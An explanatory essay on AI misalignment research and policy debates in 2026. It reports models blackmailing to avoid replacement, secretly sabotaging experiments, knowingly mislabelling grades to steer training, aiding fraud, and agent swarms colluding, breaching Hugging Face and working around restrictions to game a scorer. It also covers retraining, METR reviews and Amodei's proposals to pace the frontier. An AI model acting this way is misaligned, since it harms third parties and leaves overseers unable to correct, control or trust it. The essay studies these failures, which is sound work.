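Some evidence also suggests that the models were not merely playing along with an obvious fiction. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real, it committed blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. However, the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

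### How Anthropic retrained Claude

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, earlier Claude models had resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, but by May 2026 every model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on the test, meaning it never blackmailed. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* describes Haiku 4.5 as a small model, so its score alone might have reflected a lack of ability. Lack of ability doesn't explain the same score from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic describes as a frontier model that is particularly strong at software engineering and at using tools and computers.

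In *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer version of the same work, Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the problem mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat. That training had worked well enough for models that people mostly talked to. They suspect that when a model had tools and faced a dilemma of its own, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the instructions gave it a name other than Claude.

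Kutasov and colleagues first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do wrong in situations much like those in three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Its average rate of misbehaviour across the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used responses in which the AI also reasoned about its values and ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. The correct action was the same in both sets of examples, so the added reasoning seems to have made the difference.

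They then trained on conversations unlike the tests, in which the person faced the ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice. These worked as well as their best earlier data with about a twenty-eighth as much text. In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Listing tools in ordinary safety exercises also helped a little, although the model never needed to use them.

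These results complicate the choice between autonomy and capability as the main source of risk. In the tests, the retrained models were less likely to do harm, although they had the same opportunity as before and nothing suggests that they had become less able to do it. Misalignment is therefore a third factor, which developers can reduce without cutting a model's permissions or making it weaker. But it is not wholly independent of autonomy. If Kutasov and colleagues are right about the cause, giving tools to a model whose safety training covered only chat made its mistakes more harmful and also put it in situations where that training no longer worked.

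The perfect scores should be discounted somewhat. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test, so their results partly reflect practice. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5 did. Anthropic did not train later models on those scenarios, though their training data may have included accounts of the experiment. Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognise tests probably also improved its results. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test.

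Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with small and medium-sized models, and they do not know whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable. They add that models are not yet capable enough for a failure like blackmail to be catastrophic. In their account, capability still matters because it determines how much damage a remaining flaw could do.

### Four new kinds of failure

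In 2026, Lynch and colleagues looked for new problems using simulated workplaces and an AI auditor that played the other characters, and they found four.

| Failure | What the models did | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | Secretly altered an AI experiment they objected to | Gemini 3.1 Pro in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 in 1, ten other models in none |
| Assisting fraud | Changed company records in ways that could hide a founder's misconduct | DeepSeek V4 in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in 1 |
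| Motivated mislabelling | Knowingly misgraded another model to influence future training | Five Claude models in 62% to 86% of calls, four models from other developers in 1% to 14% |
| Coaching a whistleblower | Gave a hesitant employee the evidence and wording to disclose confidential information | No reliable measure; no model leaked information itself in more than 3 of 20 runs |

The rates are not a fair ranking of the models, because the researchers searched for failures and adjusted their scenarios to particular models as they went. For the mislabelling test, they chose cases about surveillance and the welfare of AI systems, subjects on which Claude tends to have moral objections.

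Within a single model, though, the evidence of mislabelling is strong. Each grader read about an AI that had refused an instruction and had to say whether that AI had complied. Claude Opus 4.8 answered wrongly 74% of the time when it learned that the truthful answer would help train such refusals out of future models. When the researchers reversed that consequence but kept the case the same, the rate fell to 3%.

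Anthropic's fix seems to have carried over to some of these situations but not others. No Claude model sabotaged the experiment in secret, and most rarely tampered with the records, although Opus 4.6 did so in 8 of 20 runs. Several often interfered with it openly and without permission, including Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20 runs. The Claude models did much worse than the others on mislabelling. They were usually defending something they considered right, such as another AI's refusal to help with surveillance, whereas in the earlier blackmail, models were trying to avoid being replaced or to protect their assigned goals.

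The new training may be to blame, since a model taught to reason about ethics might sometimes overrule its instructions on ethical grounds, but Lynch and colleagues did not test this. Under Claude's constitution, Claude should raise concerns or decline in such cases, so the models may have learned the constitution's values better than its advice on how to act on them.

Mislabelling also shows how little access a model needs to influence outcomes. In the main experiment, the grader had no email account and only had to return one label. It had influence because people were willing to use that label without checking it. Narrower permissions would have made no difference, but redesigning the task helped. A stricter definition of compliance cut wrong answers by Claude Mythos Preview from 86% to 7%, mostly because the model declined to answer instead. When the researchers kept the looser definition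 but offered an official option to decline, Claude models often used that option, yet Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 27% of calls.

The fraud scenario shows a different weakness in human control. GPT-5.5 sometimes helped the founder mislead investors, and in other runs it used private information from his laptop to warn them without his knowledge. Lynch and colleagues think both responses were wrong and that the model should have refused to help any further. Requiring the founder to approve every step would have prevented the warnings, but it would not have prevented the fraud because he would have approved it.

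Lynch and colleagues worry most about these failures occurring together. An AI doing research might sabotage a training run it objected to, and an AI reviewer that shared the objection might choose not to report the sabotage. So far they have seen the two failures only separately. Gemini showed the clearest sabotage, and Claude was the least reliable grader.

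## The 2026 agent incidents and Amodei's case for slowing capability growth

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to capture a secret code. It had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Two of the investigators came from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research.

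Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but most of those using the message board at the time joined in. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

The July agents gained access that OpenAI had never granted, whereas the models in the blackmail experiments used email access they had been given. Permissions seem to restrain an agent only while it lacks the skill to get around them. But the barriers were also weak. The agents communicated through a shared software store, and one found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet. Better security might have stopped agents of this ability.

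### Amodei's argument

By September 2026, Amodei had abandoned his view that a substantial slowdown was untenable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues roughly as follows:

1. The July agents did little damage, but a swarm that was equally misaligned and more capable could have done catastrophic damage.
2. Capability has been rising drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI.
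3. Within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm might therefore be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. An extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.
5. So companies must slow the growth of capability to let safety work keep up.

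Amodei calls this "pacing the frontier". He does not want companies to stop training models, and he expects progress to go on seeming fast.

The first premise assumes that misalignment stays constant as capability grows. That may be too pessimistic, since Anthropic greatly reduced blackmail in its laboratory tests by changing how it trained Claude, and the next swarm might be better behaved as well as more capable. Amodei answers in his fourth premise that this kind of work takes time. His argument therefore depends on whether capability would improve faster than the methods for controlling it if companies carried on as they are.

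The claim that AI is speeding up AI research has some outside support, but much of the evidence is secret. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought the models could plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold already. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

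### Why not in 2023?

Campaigners called for a pause on giant AI experiments in 2023. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense then because nobody could say what developers would do with the extra time. Models at that time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, by contrast, misbehave in ways that researchers can examine and learn from.

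This is a good reason to think alignment research is more productive now, but a weaker reason to dismiss an earlier slowdown altogether. Amodei also values extra time because it lets the public deliberate about how to use AI, and legislators could have used that time in 2023 whether or not the models were good experimental subjects.

### Claude on real websites

Amodei warns against treating the July incident as one company's failure, since Anthropic has had similar, less severe ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given Claude that access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

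In another test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its general releases.

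On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

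Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This reduces the autonomy the models are given but not their capability. The remedy suits the false tip particularly well because Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and slowing the growth of the strongest models would not have prevented what it did.

Cutting off access has limits too. Anthropic's decision covers only its own evaluations, and its customers still connect Claude to the web. The July incident also showed that a capable enough agent may find a connection its developers thought they had closed.

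### Why METR thought the risk was low

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July, but they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit than Anthropic did to its safeguards and alignment training.

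Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that risk is low partly because the models probably have no strong hidden abilities and partly because severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk, and examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

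If the risk is low because capability is limited, each stronger model makes the reassurance less reliable unless the evidence of alignment also improves. This is probably the best independent support for Amodei's argument. However, the review was light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing.

### Three steps and five principles

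Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed with five principles for legislation. Judging by his descriptions, they fall roughly into limits on capability and rules about how companies test, monitor or use models, though he does not divide them this way himself.

| Proposal | Where it appears | What it would mainly do |
|---|---|---|
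| Embedded evaluators: outside experts with access like an employee's | Step 1 and principle 3 | Govern testing and monitoring |
| Coordination among companies in democracies on safety standards and the rate of unchecked progress | Step 2 | Both |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments, including China | Step 3 | Depends on the agreement |
| Risk assessment requirements | Principle 1 | Govern testing |
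| Testing and auditing | Principle 2 | Govern testing |
| Speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors | Principle 4 | Limit capability |
| Pacing the frontier | Principle 5 | Limit capability |

Much of a plan to slow capability therefore consists of inspection. Amodei explains that companies need embedded evaluators to verify any promise to slow down. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors and had begun working with such evaluators by November. Coordination among companies is harder because some forms of it raise legal problems that only governments can resolve. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its export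 controls.

The speed limit on self-improvement concerns autonomy as well as capability. A company that lets its models run more of its research with less supervision gives them more autonomy, and if Amodei is right about recursive self-improvement, it will also get more capable successors sooner. Requiring people to supervise that research would restrict both the models' autonomy and the pace of capability growth.

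Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, because of AI's benefits and his long-standing concern about authoritarian states. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### How to measure what is being slowed

Companies cannot agree to limit capability unless they can measure it. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a record of his company's pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and a lower loss means better predictions. He proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

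In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This supports Amodei's claim that progress has sped up, at least at OpenAI.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December by publishing Anthropic's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant.

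oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives some of his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss, 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower capability score (137 against 149). A regulator who looked only at loss would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

Kaplan also objects that companies facing a limit could change the figure by adjusting how they train a model or format the test. They might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which oaoage reports he thinks could be more dangerous. Companies are also hard to compare because each measures loss on its own code. Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

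His list mixes what a model can do with what a company uses it for, as do the measures Anthropic proposed in September. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as saying it included computing power because it is among the easiest inputs to verify.

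*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing research by moving computing power to other work. In its example, a company cuts capability research from 66% to 20% of its computing power and uses 51% to serve customers. The company would log every job run on its chips for auditors to check. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

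According to Kaplan's post, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for international agreements, because groups with modest, unmonitored clusters might soon be able to train dangerous models. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more. The worry is serious for treaties that monitor only large clusters, but less so for a plan to slow a few leading companies, because their research still needs a great deal of computing power even if training each finished model does not.

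### Who should set the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is probably sincere and agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he argues that a company leading the race should not write its rules. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Each of his proposals also benefits Anthropic.

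Karpf is most persuasive about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects evaluators without government backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain Enron. They would earn far less than the company's own staff, and many would end up applying for jobs at the company. If the company's backers raised their pay to match, the evaluators would no longer be independent.

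METR's record on independence is mixed so far. It publicly criticised Anthropic's safety case when Anthropic could have blocked the review, which suggests that METR has not been captured. But Anthropic's redactions in November showed how much control a company keeps over what evaluators can tell the public. Staff also move from companies to evaluators, as well as the reverse. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes leaving Anthropic for METR and argues that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety.

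Amodei's second essay partly answers Karpf's objection because it asks for laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei and agrees with him that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect companies from liability. A law that required every company to do what Anthropic already does would still suit Anthropic, but under Amodei's proposals courts and state legislatures could demand more.

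Mowshowitz mainly disagrees with Amodei about whether careful work is enough. Amodei believes developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, but Mowshowitz complains that he doesn't argue for this. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems. He also objects to the "Race to the Top", Amodei's name for the strategy of leading the industry so that others copy Anthropic's safety practices. He thinks it encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence too, and that the practices they would copy are still "woefully inadequate". Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field and that a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully, which makes staying in front harder to justify.

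Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question whether capability is the right thing to focus on. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take automated AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They recommend reforming institutions and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

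Resilience has a practical advantage over pacing because it helps no matter which company or country built the AI and does not depend on anyone's promise to slow down. Hugging Face would have been harder to attack if nobody had left working passwords on the internet. But the July incident is harder to fit with the idea that organisational change sets the pace, because the attack did not require any customer to adopt anything. The agents were still in a test, and Hugging Face had no part in the decision to run them.

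### Should AI make the decisions?

In late November 2026, Axios reported that some people inside Anthropic believed sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over decisions that people now make. Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will" to AI, and he argued that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Axios stood by its report, which had included Anthropic's response. Both accounts can be true, since some employees may hold a view that their chief executive rejects.

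Amodei accused Axios of confusing AI that governs society with AI that completes a particular task from beginning to end. He opposes the first but is much more favourable to the second, which he says could bring economic gains or save lives in work such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He would slow or stop this automation in some cases, for example when it threatens severe job losses or when AI helps to develop the next generation of AI without enough human supervision.

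So Amodei wants to slow capability growth but does not oppose giving agents more autonomy at work. He also does not think his competitors differ much from him. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", Amodei replied that all the companies are automating more and more complex work, whatever slogans they use about human control.

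His distinction is clear enough for a single task but may be harder to maintain over many. Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science because the systems that run them will be too complicated. That could happen through thousands of separate decisions to let AI finish a job, even if no government agreed to hand over power.
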